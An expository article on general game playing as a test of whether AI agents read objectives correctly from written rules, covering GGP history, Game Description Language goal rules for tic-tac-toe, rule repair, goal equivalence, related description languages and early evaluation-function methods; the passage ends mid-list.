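# General game playing as a test of whether AI agents read objectives correctly from written rules

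## What general game playing is and what it asks a program to read

General game playing (GGP) is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play games from written rules. These programs "don't know the rules until the game starts", as Genesereth and Björnsson (2013) write in *The International General Game Playing Competition*. A program receives a description of the game, works out from it which moves are legal and what counts as winning, and then plays without human help.

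General game players are usually contrasted with chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it could not have played draughts because it had no way to take in the rules of another game. Its programmers had studied chess, decided which features of a position matter, and built their conclusions into the machine.

### From Metagame to the Stanford competition

*Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2026) traces general game playing back to a 1968 paper by the French researcher Jacques Pitrat. Barney Pell, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, made the argument that shaped the field's later development in *METAGAME* (1992). He began with the old assumption that better thinking wins more games, so a tournament can measure intelligence. He thought specialisation had broken that link, because people did most of the analysis of a game before their program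 played it. A win might therefore show only that the programmer understood the game.

He made the point with a thought experiment called the "Gamer's Dilemma". A researcher will soon receive the rules of a game that a group of people or programs already play well. He gets a fixed amount of time to write a program that will compete against them, and his pay depends on its results. Experts on computer game-playing can tell him in advance to use the latest version of Deep Thought (Deep Blue's predecessor) if the game turns out to be chess. If it is a game they haven't studied, they can give him little advice. He can have his program search many moves ahead, but he has to discover for himself which positions are worth reaching. He can program an expert's knowledge, but he has to find an expert first. Even the learning programs of the time mostly needed strong opponents to learn from.

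Pell proposed Metagame as a remedy. Programs would receive the rules of new games from a known class and play each other at them. A public generator would produce the games, because Pell expected that researchers would try to guess the tastes of human designers. Researchers could study the generator to learn what kind of game to expect, but they wouldn't know which specific games it would produce.

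Pell's first class of games, "symmetric chess-like games", includes chess, draughts, shogi and many games invented by his generator. As he defined the class in *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (1992), a player's goal can be to eliminate certain pieces, leave the opponent without a move, or get certain pieces to particular squares. Two games could therefore share a board and pieces but have different winning conditions. The software Pell distributed, described in *METAGAME Game-Playing Workbench 2.0.0*, included "lose" versions of chess and checkers alongside the ordinary ones. He also wrote a player, METAGAMER, that used the rules of each game to build its own way of evaluating positions. In his thesis, *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (1993), he argued that strong play under these conditions is evidence that the program, rather than its designer, did the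 analysis.

The first commercial product of this kind was Jeff Mallett and Mark Lefler's Zillions of Games, released in 1998. It read a game's rules from a text file and could play the game immediately. It shipped with more than 300 games and puzzles, and by November 2017 its website held 2,577 rule files, many of them written by users. An author of a new game chose its winning conditions from a fixed set, such as checkmate, stalemate, capture, a pattern of pieces or a count of them. Other goals, such as connecting two sides of the board in Hex, needed a hand-made workaround.

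Stanford University's logic group then turned GGP into an organised research field. Its annual competition, which ran from 2005 to 2016, used the Game Description Language (GDL), a logic language in which an author can define a goal from scratch. Ten to fifteen programs entered in a typical year, according to Genesereth and Björnsson. The organisers liked to alter familiar games, such as by putting checkers on a cylindrical board or running nine games of tic-tac-toe in parallel. Interest later declined, which Miernik and colleagues attribute partly to GDL, because playing from it required slow logical inference and games with complicated rules needed very long descriptions.

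### A match, step by step

In GGP, a game has a finite number of positions, including a starting position, and rules that fix the legal moves and their effects. A role is a player's place in the game, such as X or O in tic-tac-toe. A terminal state is a position in which the game is over. In tic-tac-toe, this happens when a player has three in a line or the board is full. A goal rule assigns each role its score in a position, by convention between 0 and 100. In tic-tac-toe, a player who completes a line scores 100 and the other scores 0, while a full board without a line gives both players 50. The win condition is whatever earns a role the best score, in this case a line of its own marks.

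A match runs like this:

1. A referee program, the game manager, sends each player a start message. It contains the player's role, the full rules in GDL, and two time limits.
2. The start clock runs. Players analyse the rules in whatever way their authors saw fit, and report when they are ready.
3. Play begins. At every step the manager asks all the players for a move, and each must answer before the play clock runs out. (In tic-tac-toe the player whose turn it isn't submits a move that does nothing.) If an answer comes late, the manager picks some legal move on the player's behalf.
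4. The manager computes the new position, tells everyone which moves the players made, and repeats the last step until it reaches a terminal state. Then it works out the scores.

Time limits are short. In a sample match that the organisers published in 2005, players had 90 seconds to prepare and 30 seconds for each move, whereas Pell had once suggested 24 hours of preparation and 20 minutes a game. The 2005 contest also withheld the names of the games, so a program given the rules of tic-tac-toe could not use the name to look up what its author knew about the game.

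The competition programs received the goal in a form they could not easily misunderstand, because a logical reasoner can take the GDL rules and a position and compute exactly who has won. Genesereth and Björnsson observe that powerful reasoners for GDL are available but leave the real problems of the field unsolved. Those problems lie in choosing good moves when the opponents are unpredictable and the number of positions is enormous.

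A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text, and an LLM agent is an LLM that chooses actions in an environment over several steps. Given the rules of a game in English and a view of the board, the agent can reply with a move. Unless someone supplies a separate program that computes the scores, its grasp of the goal depends on how well it reads the rules.

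### Four abilities behind one result

Suppose such an agent plays X and wins. At least four abilities could have contributed:

- Stating the goal. Asked how X wins, the agent answers "three Xs in a row, column or diagonal".
- Recognising the goal. Shown a board with Xs on three squares of a diagonal, it answers that X has won.
- Planning towards the goal. It finds the move that makes two threats at once, of which O can block only one.
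- Pursuing the goal. Having found that move, it plays it, and does not (say) let a human opponent win out of politeness or choose a square because people usually open there.

In practice, the ability to state a goal and the ability to recognise when it has been met do not always occur together. A competition program from 2005 could recognise a win and plan for it without being able to state anything in English. A child who has just heard the rules can often recite them but still overlook a diagonal on the board. An LLM agent could state the goal flawlessly by copying the relevant sentence from its instructions.

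The result of a game is a poor measure of any of the four abilities. If both sides choose their squares at random, X wins about 58% of the time without understanding the game. If both sides play perfectly, every game is a draw, so an agent with all four abilities never beats a competent opponent. Pell's worry about wins also applies here, because a win doesn't show whether the program or its programmer did the analysis. With a language model, the analysis could also have come from all the people who have written about tic-tac-toe.

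### What counts as a misread objective

The useful question is then narrower than whether the agent plays well. Take $T$ to be the set of terminal states that legal play can reach. Write $u_r(t)$ for the score that the rules give role $r$ in terminal state $t$, and $\hat{u}_r(t)$ for the score that the agent takes the rules to give. The agent has misread the objective if

$$\hat{u}_r(t) \neq u_r(t) \quad \text{for at least one } t \in T.$$

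An agent that scores outcomes as 1, 0 and −1 instead of 100, 50 and 0 has still read the rules correctly. An agent can also be wrong about impossible positions, such as a board with nine Xs, without having misread the rules.

The definition puts bad planning to one side. An agent that knows exactly which final boards are wins, and blunders on the way there, has misread nothing. The polite agent that lets its opponent win hasn't either, since it knows what the rules reward and is after something else. (From its moves alone it may look just like an agent that has the goal backwards, which is one reason to ask about statements and judgements of positions as well.)

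Misreadings also vary widely in how many positions they cause an agent to misjudge. Tic-tac-toe has 958 different final boards, counting rotations and reflections separately: X has won on 626, O has won on 316, and 16 are draws. An agent that overlooked diagonals would miss the win on 267 of these boards, and on most of those it would think the game was still going. It would be right about the other 691, so a test using only a handful of positions could easily miss the error. In the "reverse" version of the game, three in a line loses. An agent that still applied the ordinary goal would be wrong on 942 boards and right only on the draws.

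A small misreading of the objective can still make an agent play badly. In tic-tac-toe, an agent that scores a draw as 0, the same as a loss, is wrong about 16 of the 958 possible final boards. But good play by both sides leads to a draw, and once this agent can no longer win, its scoring gives it no reason to block the opponent's line.

### Written instructions and the "Gardner test"

People increasingly give AI systems written instructions and let them act on them. Someone who asks an agent to "cut our storage bill" probably does not want it to delete the backups, though that would cut the bill. When such a task goes wrong, it is often hard to tell whether the agent misread the request, understood it and failed, or pursued something else, because nobody wrote down in advance how good each possible outcome would be. The rules of a game settle the value of every final position, which leaves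 much less room for dispute. Genesereth has long had uses outside games in mind, and Hsu's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules* quotes him on applications "in any situation with a set of rules that needs to be followed". The results may not carry over fully, because office instructions, unlike game rules, are incomplete. An agent that reads a small, exact objective correctly has passed a fairly easy test, but one that misreads it gives good reason to worry about how it would handle vaguer objectives.

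Vinay K. Chaudhri proposes turning this into a standard test in *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, which Scientific American had published by November 2025. According to the magazine, Chaudhri formerly led AI research at SRI International and also taught logic programming at Stanford. In his "Gardner test", an AI system learns the rules of a game only when the game begins and must then play by them without human intervention. The test differs from GGP in giving the rules in a natural language such as English, which Chaudhri thinks language models have made feasible.

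The name honours Martin Gardner, who wrote a column on mathematical games for the magazine for 25 years. The magazine has republished his 1957 article on tic-tac-toe as *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe*, and Chaudhri credits him with pointing out variations such as the reverse game. The test would start with staples of the GGP competitions (Connect Four, Hex, Pentago) and add games that Gardner wrote about. To pass, a system should be able to take up any strategy game on the spot, so mastering a fixed list would not be enough. Chaudhri contrasts this with AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. It needed the rules of each game before training started and would be unable to play a new one.

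He argues for the test largely on safety grounds. He describes a prompt to a language model as closer to a suggestion than to a set of rules, and he worries about what that means for military rules of engagement or for money with built-in conditions on its transfer. Under his standard, a system that breaks even one rule fails.

That criterion covers legality well but reveals little about whether an agent has understood the objective. In reverse tic-tac-toe, where three in a row loses, an agent that tries to make three in a row has the goal backwards. If it waits its turn and marks only empty squares, a referee checking for broken rules would find none. The agent would lose, but a weak player who had read the rules correctly might lose too.

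## How a formal description states who wins

A GDL description gives general conditions for each score rather than a list of winning positions. Such a list would be manageable for tic-tac-toe, but chess has something like $10^{30}$ positions. A rule interpreter, a program that computes legal moves, next positions and scores exactly from a formal description, applies the conditions to whatever position comes up. GDL is not limited to board games. In *Specifying Multiagent Environments in the Game Description Language*, Schiffel and Thielscher use it to specify a large class of environments with several agents.

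### The keywords

Eight words have a fixed meaning in GDL, and authors make up nearly all the other names.

| Keyword | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `role(P)` | P is one of the players |
| `init(F)` | the fact F holds at the start |
| `true(F)` | F holds now |
| `legal(P,A)` | P may choose the move A now |
| `does(P,A)` | P chooses A in this step |
| `next(F)` | F will hold after this step |
| `terminal` | the game is over |
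| `goal(P,N)` | P scores N if the game ends here |

(There is also a built-in test, `distinct`, for whether two names differ. Newer descriptions, such as the tic-tac-toe example in the lecture slides by Strass (2026), *Game Description Language*, also use `base` and `input` to list in advance every fact and move that could come up.)

A position is a set of facts. A tic-tac-toe position has ten. Nine describe the squares, such as `cell(2,2,x)` for an X in the centre or `cell(3,1,b)` for a blank corner, and one records the turn, such as `control(o)` when it is O's move.

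A rule consists of a conclusion, the sign `:-` for "if", and conditions with commas between them for "and". Names that begin with a capital letter are variables. For example:

```
legal(P, mark(I,J)) :- true(control(P)), true(cell(I,J,b)).
```

Under this rule, the player whose turn it is may mark any blank square. The `next` rules then put the mark on the board, pass the turn to the other player and copy the remaining squares into the new position. The copying rules are needed because in GDL a fact disappears after each step unless a rule renews it.

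### Scoring a board by hand

These rules settle the result of tic-tac-toe:

```
terminal    :- line(x).
terminal    :- line(o).
terminal    :- not open.

goal(x,100) :- line(x).
goal(x,50)  :- not line(x), not line(o), not open.
goal(x,0)   :- line(o).
goal(o,100) :- line(o).
goal(o,50)  :- not line(x), not line(o), not open.
goal(o,0)   :- line(x).

line(M)     :- row(I,M).
line(M)     :- column(J,M).
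line(M)     :- diagonal(M).

row(I,M)    :- true(cell(I,1,M)), true(cell(I,2,M)), true(cell(I,3,M)).
column(J,M) :- true(cell(1,J,M)), true(cell(2,J,M)), true(cell(3,J,M)).
diagonal(M) :- true(cell(1,1,M)), true(cell(2,2,M)), true(cell(3,3,M)).
diagonal(M) :- true(cell(1,3,M)), true(cell(2,2,M)), true(cell(3,1,M)).

open        :- true(cell(I,J,b)).
```

Take a board on which X holds (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), and O holds (1,2) and (1,3). A rule interpreter would score it like this:

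1. The position contains `cell(1,1,x)`, `cell(2,2,x)` and `cell(3,3,x)`. With M standing for x, these facts satisfy the first `diagonal` rule, which gives `diagonal(x)`.
2. From `diagonal(x)`, the third `line` rule gives `line(x)`.
3. From `line(x)`, the first `terminal` rule gives `terminal`. The game is over.
4. Also from `line(x)`, the interpreter gets `goal(x,100)` and `goal(o,0)`.
5. No other score follows. A win for O would need `line(o)`, and O has only two marks on the board. The rules for 50 apply only if `line(x)` fails.

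The last step depends on the closed-world assumption, under which anything the interpreter cannot derive counts as false. The rules don't state that O has no line, but the interpreter tries to derive `line(o)`, fails, and treats `not line(o)` as true. To prevent circular reasoning, GDL forbids defining something in terms of its own negation, so every position has exactly one set of consequences.

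Under this assumption, if someone leaves out the two rules for 50, thinking that a draw is worth nothing, both players would have no score on the 16 drawn boards, rather than a score of 0.

### The description as a transition system

He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)*, set out the standard meaning of a GDL description as a state transition system, that is, a set of positions with moves leading from one to another. Let $G$ be the description. For a position $S$, write $S^{\text{true}}$ for its facts with `true` wrapped around each one. If $A$ is a joint move, with one action for each player, write $A^{\text{does}}$ for the same thing with `does`. The symbol $\models$ means "has as a consequence". Then:

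- the starting position is the set of all $f$ with $G \models \texttt{init}(f)$;
- the move $a$ is legal for player $p$ in $S$ if $G \cup S^{\text{true}} \models \texttt{legal}(p,a)$;
- after the joint move $A$ in $S$, the new position is the set of all $f$ with $G \cup S^{\text{true}} \cup A^{\text{does}} \models \texttt{next}(f)$;
- $S$ is terminal if $G \cup S^{\text{true}} \models \texttt{terminal}$.

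The scores form a relation between players, numbers and positions:

$$g = \{(p, n, S) : G \cup S^{\text{true}} \models \texttt{goal}(p,n)\}$$

Because $g$ is a relation, the definition allows a player to have two scores in the same state, or none. The score $u_r(t)$ of role $r$ in terminal state $t$ is well defined only if $g$ relates $r$ and $t$ to exactly one number.

GDL also restricts where the keywords may appear. For instance, `goal` and `terminal` may not depend on `does`, so a score can depend only on the position, not directly on the move that produced it. If a game rewards the player who took the last counter, the position has to include a record of who took it.

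### Seventeen rules for one goal

Only six of the seventeen rules above contain the word `goal`. To understand `goal(x,100) :- line(x)`, a reader has to find the definition of `line`, which depends on `row`, `column` and `diagonal`. Those depend in turn on facts about squares, which come from the `next` rules. The name `line` helps people (and perhaps language models), but a rule interpreter ignores the word's ordinary meaning. If an author defined `line` as holding the four corners, the six goal rules would look exactly the same.

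The objective also depends on how the `terminal` and `goal` rules work together. A `goal` rule can apply in the middle of a game, but the score counts only when the game is over. If an author deletes the first two `terminal` rules, play continues until the board is full. Of the 126 ways to fill the board with five Xs and four Os, 36 give both players a line. On those boards, the unchanged `goal` rules give each player scores of both 100 and 0.

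Small mistakes in other rules can be worse. If the description leaves out the rule that copies blank squares into the next position, all the blanks disappear after X's first move. The interpreter can then no longer derive `open`, so the game ends as a draw, with 50 points each. Another tempting mistake is to shorten the first two `terminal` rules to `terminal :- line(M)`. The variable `M` can stand for b as well as x and o, and the empty board is full of lines of blanks, so the starting position would already be terminal.

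### Well-formed games

A description can obey all the restrictions on syntax and still produce a hopeless game. The GGP competition therefore normally required its games to be well-formed, which He and colleagues define by three conditions:

- Termination: every sequence of legal moves ends in a terminal state after finitely many steps. Without this condition, a match might go on forever and never produce a score.
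- Playability: every player has at least one legal move in every non-terminal position that play can reach. If a player had none, the match would get stuck, and the game manager couldn't choose a move on the player's behalf either.
- Weak winnability: for each player, some sequence of moves by everyone leads to a terminal state in which that player scores 100. The opponents may have to cooperate, so the condition rules out games that a player can never win but doesn't make a game fair.

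These three conditions don't guarantee that each player gets exactly one score in every final position. The version of tic-tac-toe that continues until the board is full meets all three, but it gives each player two scores on 36 boards. Tic-tac-toe without the rules that award 50 also meets them, but it gives neither player a score for a draw. Anyone who uses a description as a standard for judging objectives has to check separately that its scores are unique and complete.

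Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee that the author has written down the right goal. If the two `diagonal` rules are missing, the game still ends, everyone can move, and both players can win, but the game is no longer tic-tac-toe.

### Repairing a broken description

Theorem provers could check whether a Game Description Language (GDL) description had a given property, but people had to fix faulty descriptions by hand. Researchers then automated the repairs. Their smallest example has one player and two moves, left and right. Moving left loses and moving right would win, but only left is legal, so the player can never win. Adding one rule that makes right legal repairs the game.

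A repair in their sense is a set of changes to the `legal` and `next` rules. It may delete a rule, change its conclusion, add or remove conditions, or add a limited number of new rules. It may not change the goal rules or the starting position, because that "would be akin to defining a new game". The user specifies the properties that the repaired game must and must not have in a temporal logic, which can describe the current position and the ones that follow it. The user also gives each kind of change a numerical weight. A minimal repair meets all the requirements with the lowest total weight.

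One of the paper's proofs shows why repairs should be kept small. Under mild conditions, some repair always makes a broken description well-formed. But the repair used in the proof replaces the original game with one that ends after a single round, with a win for one player or another.

In a test of the method on tic-tac-toe, the rule that returns the turn to X after O has moved was deleted, and the repair had to produce a well-formed game of at most nine steps. The lowest-cost repair, with a cost of 1, added the bare fact `next(control(x))`. This gives both X and O the turn in every position from the second step onwards, so the result is a well-formed but different game in which the players mark squares simultaneously.

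They then added the requirement that X must not hold the turn permanently, which raised the minimum repair cost to 2. One repair at that cost restored the original rule. Another gave X the next turn whenever it had not just marked square (1,1), so both players could still move at the same time in some positions. Once the authors also required that exactly one player has the turn at every step, all the minimum-cost repairs were equivalent to the original. One of these gives X the turn after X has done nothing, which happens only when O is moving. Finding the first minimum-cost repair took a laptop about 35 seconds for the first task, 51 for the second and 122 for the third.

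So a person who knows what the game should be still has to add a missing requirement each time the method produces an unwanted repair. The method also can't correct a wrong goal, because it never changes the goal rules.

The problem is hard in theory as well. Deciding whether there is a repair within a given cost limit is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works whatever happens next. Here the choice is a repair, and it must work for every possible play of the game. Deciding whether some minimum-cost repair includes a particular change is harder still ($\Delta_3^P$-complete), and finding a minimum-cost repair is complete for the corresponding class of search problems, $F\Delta_3^P$.

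Deciding whether a repair within the budget exists is easier if the user lists only properties that the game must not have. The problem is then NP-complete, like many scheduling and routing problems that software routinely handles at moderate sizes. Weak winnability fits this form because the property to avoid is "this player never ends with 100", and one play in which the player ends with 100 refutes it.

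### When two descriptions state the same goal

We learn little by comparing the goal rules of two descriptions word for word, because identical goal rules can rest on different definitions of `line`, and differently worded ones can have the same meaning. We have to compare the whole descriptions. (*Tools for Mathematical Ludology*, a 2019 paper, proposes a mathematical study of relationships between games more generally.) There are at least three reasonable standards for comparing descriptions, each looser than the one before.

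The strictest standard is identity up to renaming. Two descriptions $G$ and $G'$ meet it if consistently replacing names in $G$, other than keywords, produces $G'$. The order of the rules and the choice of variables don't matter. For example, changing `line` to `p17` everywhere doesn't change the goal. This standard is easy to understand, but it misses many pairs of equivalent descriptions. The repaired description that gives X the turn after X has done nothing plays exactly like the original, but no renaming turns one into the other.

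A second standard is equal scores on all reachable final positions. It requires a way of matching the positions of the two games, say $t$ with $f(t)$, so that the starting positions correspond and corresponding moves lead to corresponding positions. The two descriptions state the same goal if, for every role $r$ and every terminal state $t$ that legal play can reach,

$$u'_r(f(t)) = u_r(t)$$

He and colleagues call two descriptions equivalent when the same moves are legal in every position and lead to the same next position. That is enough in their setting because the goal rules stay fixed, but in general the scores need checking as well.

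Two goal rules can differ and still give the same result on every reachable board. Suppose one author writes `goal(x,0) :- line(o)` and another adds the condition `not line(x)`. The rules disagree on boards where both players have a line, but ordinary tic-tac-toe stops at the first line, so no such board is reachable. Checking all 958 final boards would confirm that the rules agree. Nobody can check every position in a game like chess, so one has to find a proof or rely on a sample.

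The loosest standard is equal preferences after rescaling. Here there must be constants $a_r > 0$ and $b_r$ for each role such that

$$u'_r(f(t)) = a_r\,u_r(t) + b_r$$

The constants $a_r = 1/50$ and $b_r = -1$ convert scores of 100, 50 and 0 to 1, 0 and −1. A player who wants the highest average score will make the same choices with either set of scores.

Two descriptions can rank the outcomes of a game in the same order and still call for different play. Suppose both give 100 for a win and 0 for a loss, but one gives 50 for a draw and the other gives 10. A player can take a certain draw or play on with a 30% chance of winning and a 70% chance of losing. Playing on is worth 30 points on average in either description, so the player should take the draw when it is worth 50 and play on when it is worth 10. This difference can't occur in a game with only wins and losses, because the best choice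 is always the one with the higher chance of winning, as long as a win scores more than a loss.

Swapping the 100s and the 0s in the tic-tac-toe rules gives the reverse game, which fails all three standards when we match each board with itself.

### Win conditions in other languages

Ludii, a language for traditional strategy games, has built-in concepts such as a line. An author can state in a single clause that a line of three wins, because Ludii's own software defines what a line is. According to Miernik and colleagues, this keeps descriptions short but requires a few thousand keywords. Ludii's library holds more than 1,400 games.

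*Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) introduces a smaller language in the style of Ludii that runs on graphics processors. A Ludax description includes end conditions, which the program checks in order. Connect Four has two: `(if (line "token" 4) (mover win))`, and then a draw if the board is full. "Mover" is whoever has just played, so one clause covers both players.

In Ludax, the order in which a game's end conditions are checked can decide who wins. In Yavalath, a game on a hexagonal board, four in a line wins but three in a line loses. The Ludax version checks for four first. A line of four contains a line of three, so checking in the opposite order would turn a winning move into a losing one. In GDL, the order of the rules has no effect, so the author would have to write an exception for lines of four into the rule for losing.

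The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) describes games in the style of the old Atari console. Each file lists the conditions that end the game, such as all objects of one kind disappearing, and marks each condition as a win or a loss. Points come mostly from separate rules about what happens when objects collide. A player can therefore score points and still lose, so someone reading the file has to know whether the objective is to win or to score points.

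Regular Games, a language by Miernik and colleagues, describes a game as a network of nodes with actions on the links between them. Actions can change the players' scores, which are stored in a variable called `goals`. The scores become final when play reaches the node `end`. This guarantees each player exactly one score, which GDL doesn't. But if a game's author forgets to set a player's score, the player gets the default value without warning, whereas in GDL the score would be missing.

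A proper description in the language must meet certain conditions, including that the game is finite and that somebody can always move until it ends. Checking these conditions is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it can require memory that grows exponentially with the length of the description.

### Hidden information and goals about knowledge

In basic GDL every player always knows the full position, which rules out poker and most other card games. Schiffel and Thielscher (2014), in *Representing and Reasoning About the Rules of General Games With Imperfect Information*, extend the language to GDL-II by adding two keywords. The first, `random`, names a player that chooses among its legal moves at random. The second, `sees(P,F)`, determines what each player finds out after a step. Players no longer learn of each other's moves unless a `sees` rule tells them.

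One of the paper's examples is tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the other's marks. The players learn only whose turn it is, so X may understand what a line is without knowing whether O is about to complete one. In the paper's version of the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses between three doors without seeing which one hides a car, and the score depends on where the car is. The rules state the goal as exactly as before, but the player can't always tell whether a position satisfies it.

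GDL-II can describe games in which players are unsure of their own goals. The game begins with a hidden random move that selects one of several goals, a device that Schiffel and Thielscher take from the game theorist John Harsanyi. The players know the full rules, including the list of possible goals, but not which one was selected.

Some goals depend on what players know. In the Russian Cards problem, Alice and Bob want to tell each other which cards they hold, but they can only talk in public, and a third player, Cath, must learn nothing about either hand. GDL-II can't express this goal because its goal rules can't refer to what a player knows. *GDL-III* (Thielscher, 2017) adds the keyword `knows`, so Alice's goal rule can require it to be common knowledge that Cath doesn't know any of the others' cards. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows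 it, and so on.) The rules specify only what players can see and do, and the game-playing program has to work out from this what everyone knows.

Even in a game with finitely many positions, what players know about each other's knowledge can become more and more complicated without limit, and in GDL-III the end of the game may depend on it. Thielscher uses this to encode an arbitrary computer program as a game between Ann, Bob and the random player, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every GDL-III description, whether the game ever ends.

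## How game programs turned a goal rule into good moves

A goal rule gives the score of a finished game, but a program has to choose its first move long before then. In tic-tac-toe this hardly matters, because a computer can follow every line of play to its end. The standard method is minimax search, which works backwards from the final boards. It picks the move with the best score on the program's turns and assumes the opponent will pick the move that leaves the program with the lowest score. In chess or Othello the search has to stop partway, at positions where nobody has won yet.

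Entrants in the GGP competition used two main methods to turn a goal rule into good moves. The early winners built an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good an unfinished position is. Most later winners played the game to the end many times, largely at random, and averaged the scores.

### Measuring how nearly the goal is met

A GGP program has to build its evaluation function from the rules, usually within minutes. Fluxplayer, the 2006 champion, built one from the goal rule itself. Schiffel and Thielscher (2007), in *Fluxplayer*, use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, to measure how close a position comes to meeting the winning condition. Each basic fact $a$ gets one of two values in a position $z$:

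$$\text{eval}(a,z)=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } a \text{ holds in } z\\ 1-p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Longer conditions get their values from their parts:

$$\text{eval}(f\wedge g,z)=T(\text{eval}(f,z),\text{eval}(g,z))$$
$$\text{eval}(f\vee g,z)=S(\text{eval}(f,z),\text{eval}(g,z))$$
$$\text{eval}(\neg f,z)=1-\text{eval}(f,z)$$

Here $T$ is a numerical version of "and", and $S$ is the matching version of "or". A simple choice is $T(x,y)=xy$ and $S(x,y)=x+y-xy$.

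If $p$ were 1, a row with two Xs would be worth 0, the same as an empty row, because a single false condition makes the whole product zero. So $p$ has to be a little lower. Michulke and Schiffel, in *Distance Features for General Game Playing Agents*, use 0.9 for true facts and 0.1 for false ones in a simplified version of Fluxplayer's function. With those numbers, a line in tic-tac-toe has these values for X:

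| Xs on the line | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.729 |

So the program scores two marks in a line higher than one, though nobody programmed it to value two in a row. The same arithmetic also favours the centre as an opening move. If we combine all eight lines with $S$, a first X is worth about 0.039 in the centre, 0.032 in a corner and 0.024 on an edge, because those squares lie on four, three and two lines.

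The plain product runs into trouble with long conditions. Since $0.9^7$ is about 0.48, a goal with seven conditions, all of them met, would come out as more false than true. Schiffel and Thielscher therefore add a threshold $t$, above 0.5 and no higher than $p$. Whenever both parts of an "and" are more true than false, the result is at least $t$:

$$T(x,y)=\begin{cases}\max(T'(x,y),\,t) & \text{if } \min(x,y)>0.5\\ T'(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

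For $T'$ they use a member of the Yager family, $T'(x,y)=1-\left((1-x)^q+(1-y)^q\right)^{1/q}$, with one fixed $q$ for all games.

As a side effect, the threshold makes a formula's value depend on how its conditions are grouped. Suppose $T'$ is the plain product, $p$ is 0.9, $t$ is 0.85, and the program combines the three squares of a row from left to right. Xs on the first two squares give 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085, while Xs on the last two give 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, even though the rules of tic-tac-toe don't favour either side of the board. Schiffel and Thielscher acknowledge that logically equivalent formulas can get different values, and say that a suitable $T'$ keeps the effect small. The phrasing of a goal rule could therefore affect how Fluxplayer played, but not which final boards it counted as wins.

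The program also has to take the end of the game into account. Write $\text{goal}(v)$ for the full condition under which it scores $v$, and $\text{term}$ for the condition that ends the game. Then

$$h(v,z)=\begin{cases}\text{eval}(\text{goal}(v)\vee\text{term},\,z) & \text{if goal}(v)\text{ holds in }z\\ \text{eval}(\text{goal}(v)\wedge\neg\text{term},\,z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Fluxplayer computes this for every possible score and combines the results, weighting each by its score. As a result, it avoids ending the game until it has met the goal, then tries to end it.

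Schiffel and Thielscher went through more than 400 matches from the 2006 competition to see which games suited the method. Fluxplayer did better than its own average in games where the goal was a definite list of facts, gave partial points for partial success, or involved an amount of something. It did poorly in games with what they call a nondescript goal. When the program looks a given number of moves ahead in these games, each fact in the goal is either true in every position it finds or false in all of them, so the goal gives it no reason to prefer one of those positions to another.

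### Finding the board in the rules

Partial credit works better if a program can tell how close a goal is to being met, for example whether a pawn is one square from promotion or six. That requires some notion of a board, which GDL doesn't supply. Programs couldn't infer one from the names in the rules either, because the organisers scrambled them.

Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone (2006), in *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player*, recovered such structures from the shape of the rules. Their program first looked for a successor relation, a set of facts such as `succ(1,2)`, `succ(2,3)` that puts things in order. It could then recognise a step counter, because a counter has a rule of this form, whatever its names are:

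```
next(step(X)) :- true(step(Y)), succ(Y,X).
```

The program first assumed that every kind of fact with three arguments described a board, as in `cell(2,2,x)`, where two arguments locate a square and the third gives its contents. It then played random moves and rejected any candidate board that ever had two things on the same square. It treated an object that was never in two places at once as a piece, like a chess king, and anything else on the board as a marker, like an Othello disc. To find its allies, it similarly assumed that all the players were on one team until a simulated game gave them different scores.

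From these structures the program computed features of a position, such as the coordinates of each piece or the number of markers of each type. It made two evaluation functions from each feature, one to maximise it and one to minimise it, and ran them all in parallel. At the 2005 competition, about two dozen functions shared almost 200 processes. The program did not analyse the goal rule to find out which features mattered, because goal conditions "could be arbitrarily complex". Trying both directions helped in "Nothello", an Othello variant in which the player with fewer discs wins, because one of the functions was already minimising the program's own discs.

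Choosing between the moves that the different functions produced was difficult. The program gave priority to moves from deeper searches, but Kuhlmann and colleagues regarded a principled way of choosing as an open problem. In their experiments, they picked the function for each game themselves, using their knowledge of the game. The resulting player won all 15 matches at Nothello and all 15 at a racing game called Hallway, against opponents that searched without any evaluation function. In a three-player trading game it won 11 of 25 matches, when random play would have won about nine. These results show that the program could find useful features, but the researchers decided which feature suited each game's goal.

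Fluxplayer detected structure by looking for logical properties instead of a fixed template, so it depended less on how an author had written the rules. For example, it treated a relation as a successor relation if the relation was antisymmetric and paired each item with at most one successor and at most one predecessor. Two definitions with the same meaning therefore gave the same result even if they were written differently.

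A few random games can also suggest a pattern that later play breaks. In *Automated Verification of State Sequence Invariants in General Game Playing*, which the University of New South Wales lists among work on Fluxplayer, Haufe, Schiffel and Thielscher use the rules to prove that a pattern always holds. For example, a program can prove without random play that every square always has exactly one content, by showing that this is true at the start and that no legal move can make it false.

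Michulke and Schiffel measure distance without using a board. They draw a graph whose nodes are the facts of the game, with an arrow from one fact to another if the first can be a precondition of the second. The length of the shortest path to a fact gives the minimum number of steps needed to reach it. For a piece moving from a2 to c2, their method gives one move for a rook and two for a king, and shows that a pawn can never get there. Simple board distance would be the same for all three.

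They tested the new distances in 19 games, playing an average of about 100 matches in each against the version of Fluxplayer that came fourth in the 2010 championship. Overall, the two versions performed about equally well. The new distances were more accurate but took longer to compute, so the program couldn't look as far ahead. The new version tended to do better in complicated games and worse in some simpler ones.

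### Clune's simplified games

Cluneplayer, which won in 2005, estimated the value of a position by solving a much simpler game in its place. Clune (2007), in *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, reduces every game to three quantities:

- Payoff, $P$: roughly what the goal rule would give, on a scale from 0 to 100.
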